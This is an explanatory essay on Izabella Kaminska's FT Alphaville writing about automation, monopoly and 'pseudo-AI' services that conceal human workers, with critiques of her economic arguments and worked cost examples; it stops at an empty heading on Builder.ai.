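# Izabella Kaminska's FT Alphaville writing on AI, automation and hidden human labour

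## Who Izabella Kaminska is, and the debate about robots and jobs

Izabella Kaminska is a financial journalist who wrote for FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets and finance blog, from 2008 until the start of 2022, and edited it from 2017. She wrote mainly about markets, money and cryptocurrency, but also wrote repeatedly about automation and artificial intelligence. She argued that many products sold as AI depend on people the customer never sees, and she doubted that machines were about to take over most paid work. Earlier, in posts from 2012 and 2013, she had taken the prospect of fast automation quite seriously.

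### FT Alphaville

The Financial Times launched FT Alphaville in October 2006. According to Press Gazette, the blog was meant for professionals in hedge funds, private equity and investment banking, who would get an early-morning news email, a rolling blog and a daily online discussion of the markets. Three years later it had half a million users a month, according to *'Aggressively expanding' FT Alphaville will stay free*. Because it stayed free while much of the newspaper's site did not, people outside finance could read it too, and the paper now openly seeks such readers. In November 2025 the current editor, Robin Wigglesworth, told InPublishing that the blog's free Substack newsletter was for curious readers "even if they don't work in those fields" (*Financial Times launches free FT Alphaville newsletter on Substack*).

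The posts are often short, opinionated and jokey. At the end of October that year, the home page of FT Alphaville (2014) showed notes on the Bank of Japan's bond-buying near a picture of a cast-iron skillet and a list of links, including one to an article announcing the "long-awaited arrival of artificial intelligence". Readers challenge the posts in the comments, and many of them know the subject. Wigglesworth told Sword, in *FT Alphaville Editor on engagement, contrarianism and controversy in financial services*, that he reads those comments "religiously" because he does not want to be wrong about how something works. A Kaminska post is therefore best read as an argument put to knowledgeable, sceptical readers rather than as a study, and it seldom has a study's evidence behind it.

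Kaminska joined FT Alphaville in October 2008, a month after Lehman Brothers collapsed. She had previously reported on natural gas for Platts and worked as a producer at CNBC. OuiShare Fest's *Izabella Kaminska* (2015), a conference biography, lists her subjects as commodities, central banks, finance, collateral markets and "finance 2.0". She spent nine years as a reporter on the blog and four as its editor, according to Roush's *Kaminska, editor of FT Alphaville, is departing* (2021). She was also a columnist on technology, finance and markets, according to the *About Us* page of her own site, The Blind Spot. She left at the turn of 2022 to found that site, and in its launch statement, *Welcome to the Blind Spot*, she complained that large news organisations had become afraid to question consensus.

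DSHR's Blog's *Izabella Kaminska* (2022) quotes her colleagues' farewell post, which praised her work on "everything from payments to crypto to the gig economy" and her habit of using classical Rome or Soviet planning to explain a market. Neither this praise nor the conference biography mentions AI. She seems to have come to the subject indirectly, as a finance writer who wanted to know who was really doing the work and where the profit came from.

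### The chess player in the box

The usual image for a machine that a person secretly operates is a chess-playing figure from Vienna. In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official skilled in mechanics, watched magnetic experiments at the court of Maria Theresa and told the empress that he could build something more surprising. According to *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (Evans, 1939), six months later he had built a figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a chest with a chessboard on top. He first showed it in 1770. The figure moved its own pieces and won most of its games, including those against Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon.

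A man was inside the chest the whole time, even when the exhibitor opened it before play to make it look as if it held only clockwork. The chest was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high.

He sat on a low seat that ran on greased rails, with his legs stretched out behind a drawer much shallower than it looked. The exhibitor started with the smaller of two compartments, which he had packed with thin brass parts that drove nothing, and held a candle to a little window at its back. The player was then in the larger compartment. While the exhibitor strolled round to the front again and pulled out the drawer, the player slid across behind the dummy machinery, and the exhibitor could throw open the larger compartment as well. The audience saw every part of the chest, only never all of it at the same moment. (This order comes from George Allen, a Philadelphia professor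 who knew a later exhibitor. The account that the last owner's family published in 1857 has the man sliding the other way, and Allen corrected it.)

Once the doors were shut, the player folded the false machinery back against the walls and worked by a small hidden light. The opponent's chessmen had magnets in them, and a small iron disc hung under each of the sixty-four squares. When the opponent lifted a piece, its disc dropped and swung; when he put the piece down, another disc jumped up. The player copied the move onto a pegboard and chose his reply. He then moved one end of a pantograph, a jointed linkage that reproduces a movement at a distance, to the matching hole on his board, which moved the Turk's left arm to the same square above. He also set some wheels turning, only to make noise.

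Whether using people behind a machine is deceptive depends on what the exhibitor tells the audience, and the same is true of software. Silas Weir Mitchell, in the 1857 account *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*, insists that Kempelen "very honestly represented" his chess automaton "as a bold and fortunate illusion". Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, who saw the first exhibition, was sure it was a trick but could not say how it was done. Flanagan, in *John K. Mitchell's Automaton Chess Player*, quotes him calling it "an illusion which does honor to the human mind".

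### Amazon's version

Around 2000, Amazon had tens of thousands of duplicate product pages. Its engineers tried to write software to find them and gave up. A manager, Venky Harinarayan, then patented what he called a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement", in which a central computer splits a job into small pieces, sends them to people over the internet and reassembles the answers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, the arrangement worked well enough inside the company that Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to others. Amazon Mechanical Turk opened in 2005.

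*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) describes how microwork operates. An online shop, for example, might need to know the colour of the shirt in a photograph.

1. The shop, a "requester" in Amazon's vocabulary, posts the photograph and the question as a "Human Intelligence Task" with a price, often a few cents. An employee can fill in a web form, or the shop's programmers can have their software post the task automatically.
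2. A worker somewhere in the world logs in, sees a list of tasks, picks this one and answers "blue".
3. Amazon sends the answer back along with the time taken and a string of letters and numbers that identifies the worker. The requester sees no name and no face.
4. The requester accepts the answer and pays, or rejects it and pays nothing, without having to give a reason. Amazon takes a commission.
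5. The shop's software stores "blue" and carries on.

A careful requester gives the same photograph to several workers and keeps the majority answer. The programmer's code sends a question and receives a value, just as it would with an image-recognition program. Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as "Human intelligence through an API", an API being the interface through which one piece of software uses another. The service's launch slogan was "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

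IEEE Spectrum cites research from December 2017 that put the workers' median wage at about $2 an hour, with only 4 per cent earning more than $7.25. Irani focuses more on what employers gained. Because code and spreadsheets kept the workers out of sight, start-up founders could feel like innovators rather than managers of data factories. They could also promise investors that their companies would cope with any amount of growth while employing hardly anyone, a promise of obvious interest to a reporter who covers markets.

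Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years, as TechRepublic reported in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The work had already moved to other firms. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among those that now recruit people to train models.

### What "humans behind the AI" can mean

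People who say there are humans behind the AI may mean any of three arrangements, and a fair criticism of one can be unfair to another.

Sometimes they mean pseudo-AI, where a company sells a service as AI but people do most of the advertised task. Kempelen's chess player is a pure example, apart from his candour about it. Each new customer of such a company requires more hours of human work. Its investors have therefore bought into a staffing business, even if they think they have bought into software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more user.

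Human fallback is a different arrangement, in which software handles most cases and passes the hard ones to a person. Irani's example is Willow Garage, a robotics company that used Mechanical Turk workers to help its "autonomous" robots clean houses. Its researchers said that the workers could "help us bridge the gap" until software could recognise everyday objects and plan around them. The cost of this arrangement and the accuracy of the word "autonomous" both depend on how often the machine needs help. If the software never learns to handle the hard cases, the company has to keep paying people to do so.

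Data labelling also depends on human labour that is easy to overlook. A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, and for many tasks people must first produce or check those examples, such as by marking that a picture contains a cat or that a sentence is a complaint. Mechanical Turk workers did a great deal of this. But once the developer has trained the system, it can sort the next million pictures without human help.

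The three differ in what would happen if all the workers walked out tomorrow. A pseudo-AI service would stop. A service with human fallback would keep handling the easy cases and fail on the rest. A system that used workers only to label data would run just as before, though its developer might struggle to improve it or keep it up to date.

These categories overlap in real companies. A firm can save its fallback workers' answers and later use them as training examples, so the same work serves as both fallback and labelling. A start-up can begin with staff doing everything and hope to automate the work later. If people handle seven cases in ten, the system is pseudo-AI, even if the company calls their work "fallback".

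The labour in any of the three is hidden only when users or investors do not know about it. Amazon's requesters knew that they were hiring people, but some of the companies Kaminska wrote about concealed their workers.

### The argument over robots and jobs

Hidden workers were a bigger story because so many people at the time believed that workers would soon be unnecessary. Westlake (2014) named this belief the "Robot Hypothesis" in *Our Work Here Is Done*, an essay collection from the British innovation foundation Nesta to which Kaminska contributed. According to the hypothesis, robots are learning to do work that only humans could do, and this is destroying jobs and widening the gap between rich and poor. "Robot" was used loosely to include self-driving cars, supermarket self-checkouts and translation software.

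The hypothesis grew out of work by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who observed in 2003 that computers tend to replace routine work, such as bookkeeping, more than non-routine work, such as nursing or investment banking. Routine jobs were often middle-income jobs, so the middle of the labour market was hollowing out.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT turned this into a much bigger claim. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), they argued that digital technology was improving faster than workers and institutions could adapt, and that this helped to explain why typical American incomes had stagnated while productivity grew. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), a longer and more optimistic book, they expected an enormous increase in what people could have and do, but worried that only a few would benefit. The news seemed to support their argument. Foxconn,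 which assembles Apple's products, announced plans for a million factory robots, and in 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, a figure many people have repeated in the debate. With help from a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using official ratings of how much each occupation requires things that were hard for machines, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne counted those above 0.7 as high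 risk and added up the people employed in them.

The 47 per cent figure is an estimate of technical feasibility, based on the judgments of a group of specialists in 2013 and extended by a model. Frey and Osborne suggested that the jobs might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not forecast how many of them employers would actually automate, which depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and public resistance. They also did not count the new jobs that might appear, so the figure is not a forecast of unemployment. Another weakness is that their method treats each occupation as a single block. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the exercise for the OECD in 2016, using the tasks that individual workers reported doing, they put the American share at high risk at 9 per cent, which shows how much the estimate depends on that choice of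 method.

Westlake's introduction includes some of the doubters' arguments. The economist Dean Baker blamed American inequality on "the rich writing the rules to make themselves richer", not on machines. Geoff Mulgan pointed out that people had wrongly predicted the end of work in the 1810s, the 1970s and the 1990s. Westlake replied that past false alarms do not prove the next one false, which is true but does not give much reason to believe it.

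Most people in the debate assumed that technology was advancing quickly, but Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought it was slowing down. His paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) divided modern growth into three industrial revolutions: steam and railways; electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern chemistry; and computers and the internet. The second had mattered most by far. It kept productivity growing quickly until about 1970, while the computer revolution produced only a short revival, from 1996 to 2004. Gordon added that many of the great improvements, such as moving from horse speed to jet speed or bringing water indoors, can happen only once. He asked readers whether they would give up running water and indoor toilets to keep the gadgets invented in the decade after 2002, which hardly anyone would do.

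Gordon disagreed with Brynjolfsson and McAfee of MIT over what the productivity figures showed. If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per hour should have been rising fast, but after 2004 it was not. Brynjolfsson and McAfee could reply that new technologies take decades to show up in the statistics, as electricity did while factory owners worked out how to rebuild around it. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes their view hard to test in the short run. Kaminska also disagreed with Gordon, in early posts that blamed the slow growth on monopoly rather than a shortage of inventions.

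## The early argument: technology creates abundance and monopolies ration it

In 2012 Kaminska thought that machines were already producing more than companies could sell at a profit, and that the rich world looked stagnant because the owners of capital were holding supply down. She developed the argument over several months in posts and an FT column, then took it to an extreme in her 2014 Nesta essay. The argument is an odd mixture of standard economics, science fiction and guesswork, and some parts hold up much better than others.

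### Artificial scarcity

Kaminska was optimistic at first. In *The end of artificial scarcity*, a June 2012 post, she promised readers a world "where the future is bright, not bleak". She argued that companies could make far more than they admitted, and that each industry had its own way of hiding this. Clothing makers use fashion to make last year's coat look outdated. Drug companies have patents, record companies have copyright and newspapers have paywalls. With food, society makes thinness beautiful, and sellers destroy what is left over rather than give it away.

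Kaminska expected monopolies to lose their ability to ration abundance, and free goods to flood the market. Only "quality" would still have a price, and even that price would shrink. In the end "money itself will die", because nobody would need to save for an old age in which almost everything is free.

Her list lumps together different things. A patent or copyright holds supply down, since it is a legal monopoly over something that is expensive to create and cheap to copy. Fashion affects demand, and it seems unlikely that anyone promotes thinness in order to manage a food surplus. The difference matters because a price near zero is plausible only for things that cost almost nothing to copy, such as songs, and not for coats, which each need cloth. And if competition drove the price of a new drug down to the cost of making the pill, the company that had spent years testing it would never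 get its money back, which is the usual defence of patents.

### Could full employment be unprofitable?

In August she applied the idea to unemployment, in a passage about the NAIRU, the "non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment". When unemployment falls below this rate, employers have to compete for workers, wages go up, and companies pass the cost on in higher prices. Hern (2013) quoted the passage in the New Statesman, in *Robots coming over here, taking our jobs*, and credited her as one of the first writers to convey how much automation might change.

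America in the late 1990s seemed to be an exception, with very low unemployment and little inflation. Rising productivity helps to explain this. If a company pays a worker £20 an hour to make ten items, each item costs £2 in labour. If the wage rises to £22 but the worker now makes eleven items an hour, the labour cost per item is still £2, and the company doesn't need to raise its price.

Kaminska asked whether this had gone too far, with technology making workers so productive that employing all of them would ruin their employers' profits. The NAIRU would then have to "recalibrate higher, if returns on capital investment are to be protected". This would explain a "jobless recovery", in which output recovers after a recession but employment lags.

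She was right to put this as a question, because the mechanism does not fit the concept. The NAIRU is the unemployment rate below which inflation accelerates, whereas a glut of goods makes prices fall. She also wrote that further hiring would push up unit labour costs, although higher productivity lowers them. The idea could work if the last workers hired produced things that sell for less than their wages, but then it would no longer be about inflation.

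In September she offered a broader "working theory": the financial crisis came as much from a "suddenly over-abundant and over-productive world" as from reckless lending, and a shortage of money, credit and safe assets had made it worse. She suggested that it might therefore make sense to pay people to stay at home and consume. The economist Scott Sumner (2012) disagreed. In *Will the NIRA be resurrected?*, he pointed out that Franklin Roosevelt had pressed companies to shorten the working week in July 1933, after industrial production had risen 56 per cent in four months. Production immediately began to fall, and was still below its July level in May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck the programme down.

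The comparison shows how much harm it would do to mistake a shortage of spending for a surplus of goods, though it is a bit unfair to Kaminska, since nobody would call 1933 a year of abundance. One of Sumner's readers saw this mistake in the NAIRU passage, arguing that total spending had grown quickly in the 1990s and slowly afterwards, so unemployment had risen above a NAIRU that had not moved. If this was right, unemployment could fall a long way without setting off inflation. The American rate did fall, from about 8 per cent when Kaminska wrote to 3.5 per cent at the end of 2019, with inflation still near 2 per cent.

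Sumner also asked what "overabundance" was supposed to mean. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who later contributed to the same Nesta book as Kaminska, had an answer that helps her somewhat. In *The mother of invention*, he argued that nobody had overcome actual scarcity. Poor people still need plenty of things but cannot pay for them, and entrepreneurs cater to people who can. So there can be a glut relative to what customers can afford while many of them go without. This claim is more defensible than Kaminska's, but it makes the distribution of income the source of the problem and gives technology a smaller role.

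### The new rentier class

FT Alphaville published the fullest version of the argument, "The robot economy and the new rentier class", on 10 December 2012. The post plainly struck a nerve. According to *Incorporating the Rentier Sectors into a Financial Model* (2013), on the blog Climateer Investing, Kaminska used the word "rentier" five times and her commenters added another dozen. The British magazine Liberator summarised the post two days later, and its account, Liberator's *Why robots are bad for your health* (2012), gives the steps roughly as follows:

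1. Machines raise output and reduce the number of workers that companies need.
2. Goods become so plentiful that their prices fall, and the owners of capital earn less on it.
3. The owners respond by restricting supply. They extend patents, charge for ideas they own and use their market power to stifle competitors.
4. The gains from technology therefore go to people who own patents and machines, while those who lost their jobs get neither wages nor cheap goods.

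Kaminska thought automation had brought the leisure that economists once expected from it, but without the income. She wanted society to use what she called "manna wealth" to subsidise people who had lost work to technology.

It is textbook economics that competition and cheaper production lower prices. Kaminska's claim about capital is more questionable. Frase (2012), in *Robots and Liberalism*, quotes her as saying that the world had reached "a point where technology begins to threaten return on capital". Yet on the day the post appeared, the economist Paul Krugman was writing about record corporate profits. Krugman (2012), in *Robots and robber barons*, observed that profits had surged as a share of national income while labour's share had dropped, which gave little sign that returns on capital were in danger.

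Kaminska needs the monopolists to have won already, and she used Krugman to explain how. In an FT column that month, "In an economy not so far, far away", she cited his point that market power can raise the average return on capital while reducing the return that companies expect from new investment. (A reader copied out much of the column in a MetaFilter discussion, *Debtmageddon vs the robot utopia* (2012).)

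Suppose a monopolist sells 100 units at £10 each, and each costs £4 to make. Its profit is £600. To sell 110 units it must cut the price to £9.40 for everyone, and its profit falls to £594. It therefore has no reason to expand its factory, even though the existing one is very profitable. A newcomer with no sales to protect could make those ten extra units and earn £54, so the monopolist has good reason to keep newcomers out, with a patent if it can get one. An economy full of such companies would have high profits, weak investment and low interest rates, which is what Kaminska saw around her.

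This is the best part of her case, but it doesn't depend on automation. A cement cartel would produce the same pattern with the technology of 1950. Krugman also had a separate explanation that doesn't require monopoly. Frase reports that he called it "capital-biased technological change", meaning that new machines make capital more useful relative to labour, so its owners take a larger share. Kaminska conflated the two explanations when she wrote that the fruits of innovation "have to flow to the owners of the technology" when machines replace people. But if many companies own similar machines and compete, customers get much of the benefit through lower prices, as her own account of abundance requires.

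Her evidence that monopolists were suppressing innovation is thin. She quoted the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff, who worried that "overweening monopolies stifle ideas" and that longer patents had made this worse. She also pointed to companies that make nothing and live off patent income. Such companies do add to the cost of using other people's inventions, but this doesn't show how much they slowed growth. Her theory also seems to fit almost any result, because falling profits would be a sign of abundance and rising profits a sign of successful rationing.

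She may also have focused on the wrong rentiers. The Climateer post that counted her uses of the word was mainly about a paper by the economist Michael Hudson, who says today's rentiers are in finance, insurance and property. According to Hudson, about 80 per cent of bank loans in the English-speaking world are mortgages, which push up the price of existing houses and turn rents into interest payments. None of this involves invention, so a country could have a large and growing rentier class even if it abolished patents.

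In the column, Kaminska presented the outcome as a choice between two kinds of science fiction. In *Star Trek*, machines can make anything, money has no role, and the crew explore space because they want to. In *Star Wars*, the technology is about as good, but only some factions have access to it, and Han Solo wants payment for the trip to Alderaan. She noted that the villains owned the rights to the Death Star after taking control of a trade cartel. She was joking, but the comparison illustrates her point that the same technology can exist in either kind of society. Hern made the same point with an example from the economist Noah Smith, a $5 robot that does everything you do, only better. Hern called this a utopia, unless one person owns the robot and keeps all the proceeds.

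### One company that owns everything

Kaminska's essay "Silicon Valley's God Complex", in Westlake's Nesta collection, takes up that exception. She imagines a company, "God Inc", that has come to own all the resources, patents, infrastructure and property on earth. It has no more customers to win and no more money to make. Money becomes pointless because everything comes from the company and returns to it, so people offer devotion in exchange for goods or access, which the company hands out as it pleases.

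The monopolist's only remaining fear is that somebody will break its monopoly. This gives it a motive to hide the abundance it has created, misinform people and give them only "scraps" to fight over, so that they stay too poor and distracted to compete. The monopolists in the 2012 posts ration goods to protect their profits, but this one has no use for profit and rations them to protect its power.

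Kaminska admits that the tale is far-fetched, but says that reports of wage pacts between technology companies, patent wars and attacks on competitors' websites were also far-fetched, yet true. Those reports were true, but they suggest an industry of several rivals rather than one monopolist, since wage pacts and patent wars each require at least two companies. The thought experiment is a reasonable account of what a total monopolist might want, but it does not show how Google or Apple, which compete with each other, would become one. Kaminska says little about this beyond warning that power will concentrate unless governments, antitrust authorities or the public prevent it.

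She made the same case in person when Nesta launched the book in London in June 2014. According to Motherboard's report of the panel, *Don't Fear the Robots Taking Your Job, Fear the Monopolies Behind Them*, she asked for the most extreme way in which things could go wrong, and then asked, "What happens in a world where one company owns all the stuff?" Nick Hawes, a roboticist at Birmingham, reminded the audience that robots were still bad at coping with uncertainty and understood very little. The economics writer Frances Coppola was more hopeful. Her speech, published as *Robots and the future of work* (Coppola, 2014), predicted that machines would take over drudgery and leave people to care for one another. In a reply to a reader below the text, Coppola wrote that the entire panel favoured some form of basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

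At this point Kaminska still thought that technology was speeding up. Her essay rejects Robert Gordon's thesis of a long slowdown because his trends stopped in 2007, and Google's robots, self-driving cars, drones and 3D printing had since got technology moving again, "and violently so". She suggested that this had happened either because the internet had spread knowledge too widely for anyone to suppress, or because a few companies had grown so rich that they could fund fanciful projects without worrying about the return. But a list of new products is a weak reply to Gordon, who was talking about output per hour. Self-driving cars don't raise output per hour until they carry passengers or freight in large numbers.

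Kaminska also worried about how abundance would affect people. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that economic growth would eventually free most people from work, and feared that they might suffer a kind of nervous breakdown without it. Kaminska thought this helped explain why the public put up with scarcity. In her view, societies have always given status to those who produce more, so people see a lost job as a hardship when it could be a liberation. It may be a liberation for someone with a private income, but for most people it is a hardship because the wages stop, as her own 2012 posts had stressed.

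### Two crashes, retold

In the most ambitious part of the essay, Kaminska uses this struggle over technology to explain the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. She argues that by the late 1990s investors had realised that a few internet companies would win everything and the rest would be worthless. Nobody knew which companies would win, so every stock could be worth a fortune or nothing. The losers' stocks collapsed once the leaders emerged.

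The "established capital elite" then concluded that it would lose from technology no matter who won. It moved its money into "solid, rentable, or scarce" assets, such as houses and commodities, and into huge takeovers, including the $48 billion buyout of the energy company TXU. Meanwhile, volunteers were building Wikipedia and open-source software for pleasure. Investors could not stop them by withholding funds, because the volunteers did not need any. Their free products destroyed revenues and therefore jobs, so people could no longer pay their mortgages. The Federal Reserve made things worse by raising interest rates from 2004, and the system broke down in 2008.

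In the 2012 posts, the owners of capital were a single group that restricted supply. In the new version they are two groups in conflict, an old elite that wants to slow technology down and technology companies that want to push it forward at any cost. This can explain why Google was spending so freely on robots, but it makes it harder to say who is doing the rationing.

Kaminska's historical account is mostly assertion. Jobs lost to free content cannot have been the main cause of the mortgage defaults, because American unemployment was falling from 2004 and stood below 5 per cent in 2006, when defaults began to climb. Investors did not abandon technology after 2001 either. Google sold shares to the public in 2004, and investors backed Facebook from the same year. Kaminska also cites the 2004 crisis over Royal Dutch Shell's oil reserves as a "self-inflicted resource squeeze", but Shell had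 overstated its reserves, which would have made oil look more plentiful. She is more convincing on the volunteers. People who work for nothing can undercut a monopolist in a way that a company with investors to repay cannot, which partly answers the worry that nobody would create anything if prices fell to zero.

### Who gets the gains from innovation?

The strongest figure against Kaminska's argument comes from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. *On the rise of the robots* was its reply to another FT writer, Martin Wolf, who wanted to tax the owners of new technology and redistribute the proceeds, but it applies to Kaminska as well. It says that consumers get 97 per cent of the value of innovation and entrepreneurs only 3 per cent, which would weaken the case for taxing the entrepreneurs.

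The figure comes from the economist William Nordhaus, as Computer Weekly notes. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. They captured roughly 7 per cent at first, but their extra profits shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors copied them. Everyone else got the remainder, mostly as lower prices.

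This is a serious problem for the claim that the gains "have to" go to the owners, since for half a century the vast majority did not. But it does not refute the monopoly argument, because the innovators' share was low only as long as competitors could copy them. Kaminska's complaint was that patents and market power were making copying harder, and we can't judge from an average that ends in 2001 whether she was right about later years. The average also counts only innovations that reached the market. If a monopolist buys a promising rival and shuts it down, the 97 per cent figure leaves out the loss to consumers.

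A small share can also make a few people extremely rich. Suppose an invention is worth $100 billion to Americans, with 97 per cent of that split among 330 million people and the other 3 per cent among the company's ten owners. Each American gets about $290, and each owner gets $300 million. Everyone is better off, but inequality rises. Someone who lost a job to the invention would need much more than $290 to break even.

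The Adam Smith Institute also argues that ownership will spread, because people will download designs and build robots in their sheds. It adds that productive capital will become plentiful and so lose value, as it says farmland did when farms mechanised in the 1920s and 1930s. This second argument is nearly Kaminska's own premise. Both sides expect abundance to reduce the returns on capital, but they disagree about whether the owners can stop it.

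Tim Worstall, who had argued the matter with Kaminska by email around the time of the rentier post, has since made the farming case more directly. He says in *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?* that machines have already taken the farm jobs, and that people who own neither land nor tractors now have far more food at far lower prices. That is true, and it shows that people can gain a great deal from machines they do not own. But the farm workers' descendants buy that food with wages from other jobs. Hern worried that this time there might not be enough other jobs, in which case falling prices would help only those who still had an income.

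## The argument that systems sold as AI conceal human workers

Between 2015 and 2019, Kaminska's posts on technology companies were mostly about costs that the companies' sales pitches left out. Critics who call an AI product a mechanical Turk likewise object that the pitch leaves out wages, but that complaint is hard to find in Kaminska's own writing. In the posts from those years that other writers quote, she does not accuse any company of using people to fake AI. Other journalists exposed the practice. Her posts are still useful because they explain why an investor should care about it.

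### Kaminska on driverless taxis

In October 2015 Kaminska asked "Do the economics of self-driving taxis actually make sense?" The long extract in Climateer Investing's *Arrrgh, I Was Going To Title This "Neener, Neener* (2015) is mostly about the "sharing economy" of Uber and Airbnb. She suspected that information technology was only moving existing goods around "more efficiently", with drawbacks that nobody counted: customers have to reveal their plans ever earlier so that the system can prepare, and "shabby generalists" replace skilled professionals. Airbnb, for example, tells amateurs that they can earn like hoteliers, although the business also involves laundry, repairs, supervision and insurance. This is the closest the quoted posts come to discussing hidden labour, but an Airbnb host knows who does this work.

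Kaminska's main target was Uber. She called investors' $62.5 billion valuation of the company a mystery in a September 2016 post that Climateer Investing (2016) excerpted. Another post, "The Taxi Unicorn's New Clothes", quoted the transport analyst Hubert Horan, who had found that Uber lost $2 billion on revenue of $1.4 billion in the year to September 2015. Horan concludes in the passage that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces that passengers were paying only 41 per cent of what their trips cost.

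That figure is too low. It comes from dividing $1.4 billion by total costs of $3.4 billion, but Uber's revenue was mostly its commission, and drivers kept most of each fare. If Uber took a fifth, passengers paid $7 billion for trips that cost $9 billion, so fares covered 78 per cent of the cost. Investors were still subsidising every ride, but by much less than Horan thought.

Many investors expected driverless cars to close the gap. In April 2019 Kaminska and her colleague Jamie Powell found a contradiction in the documents for Uber's stock-market flotation, which DSHR's Blog's *First We Change How People Behave* (2019) quotes. Uber said that it needed autonomous cars to stay competitive, but also that developing them was "capital and operations intensive", the opposite of a business that owns almost nothing. In an interview that September, spiked's *Uber and out* (2019), Kaminska said that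 Uber's one advantage was that the drivers owned the cars. Without drivers, she argued, the company would have to buy the cars, maintain them and absorb their loss in value, like a car-rental firm, and car rental has tiny margins.

The Financial Times later estimated that owning all four million vehicles in Uber's network would make the company's $32 billion balance sheet six times as large, which works out at about $40,000 a car (article copied in Climateer Investing, 2020). Uber sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020 and made its first annual operating profit in 2023, with human drivers. So Kaminska was right that owning a fleet would not rescue Uber, but she underestimated its existing business.

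If an AI company needs several minutes of a worker's time to serve each customer, its wage bill grows with its customer base, as Uber's spending on cars would have if it had owned them. Its shares should therefore be worth a good deal less than those of a real software company.

### The reporters who found the people

According to the New Statesman, Bloomberg in 2016 described people who spent 12 hours a day pretending to be chatbots for a start-up that said AI powered its personal assistant. Sarah O'Connor, another Financial Times writer, repeated Bloomberg's phrase for them, "humans pretending to be robots pretending to be humans", in an article that National Geographic carries. She also cited Pinterest, which paid crowdworkers to judge whether the trending searches its computers had picked were appropriate. Pinterest wasn't hiding this, since one of its developers had written a blog post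 about it.

The name "pseudo-AI" spread through a Guardian report by Olivia Solon in July 2018. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) warned that revelations about hidden workers could help bring on an "AI winter", a period in which disappointed investors stop paying for AI research. No such winter followed. Investors may have cared less about the workers than reporters expected, or the technology may have improved fast enough to make the revelations irrelevant.

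Some versions of the accusation go too far. Harvard Business Review's *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* compares AI to the Wizard of Oz, whose apparatus did nothing unless he worked its levers behind a curtain, and gives Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as one example. But Alexa's software answered most questions by itself, and people listened to a sample of the recordings to improve it.

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) sorts the work more carefully. Trainers label data, verifiers check the machine's output, and imitators do the work behind pseudo-AI. A service can run without verifiers, but its owner may keep paying them for years just to know how often it is wrong.

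Expensify, which processes business expenses, shows how hard it is to classify a company from outside. Its "SmartScan" feature was supposed to read photographed receipts automatically, but in 2017 the company admitted that it had used people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to transcribe some of them, after a worker there noticed that she could see a stranger's name and the addresses of a taxi journey. This was human fallback if SmartScan read most receipts and people typed in only the ones it couldn't read, but pseudo-AI if people typed in most of them. Customers can't tell which, because they get back the same completed form either way.

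Whether a person or software reads a receipt doesn't matter for the accuracy of an expense claim, but it matters to a customer who would not have shown the receipt to a stranger and to an investor who needs to know what processing the next million receipts will cost. A contributor to AlleyWatch, a New York technology site, argues that AI is only software and asks whether it matters how good software gets the job done.

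### What a human check costs

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops have no tills. Cameras and shelf sensors track what each customer picks up, and Amazon charges the customer's account after they leave. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was no more than 50. It also reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said these employees mostly labelled video to train the software and checked only a small minority of visits, and that nobody was watching shoppers live.

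If Amazon was right, this was mostly data labelling, with a little human checking. If The Information was right, a person was involved in most sales, though perhaps only to settle whether the customer had put back one yoghurt. The difference in cost is large. Suppose that a review takes three minutes and a reviewer costs $6 an hour, or 10 cents a minute. (Both figures are only for illustration.)

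| | 700 reviews per 1,000 sales | 50 reviews per 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per 1,000 sales | 2,100 minutes (35 hours) | 150 minutes (2.5 hours) |
| Labour cost per 1,000 sales | $210 | $15 |
| Labour cost per sale | 21 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Full-time reviewers for 10 million sales a month | about 2,330 | about 170 |

If the operator charges the shop 25 cents a sale and spends 5 cents of that on computing, it loses a cent per sale at the high rate and makes 18.5 cents at the low one. Growth doesn't help at the high rate, because ten times as many sales require ten times as many reviewers.

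A cashier who takes two minutes per customer spends 2,000 minutes on 1,000 sales. At the high review rate, the shop without cashiers uses slightly more human time than the shop with them. It could still save money, since a cashier paid $18 an hour costs 60 cents a sale, but the saving would come from moving the work to a country with lower wages.

Low wages also weaken the reason to automate. IEEE Spectrum puts the median wage of Mechanical Turk workers at about $2 an hour. At that rate, the 700 reviews would cost 7 cents a sale, and cutting them to 50 would save only 6.5 cents. A company might reasonably decide that this saving was not worth several years of engineering.

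### Nate and Builder.ai

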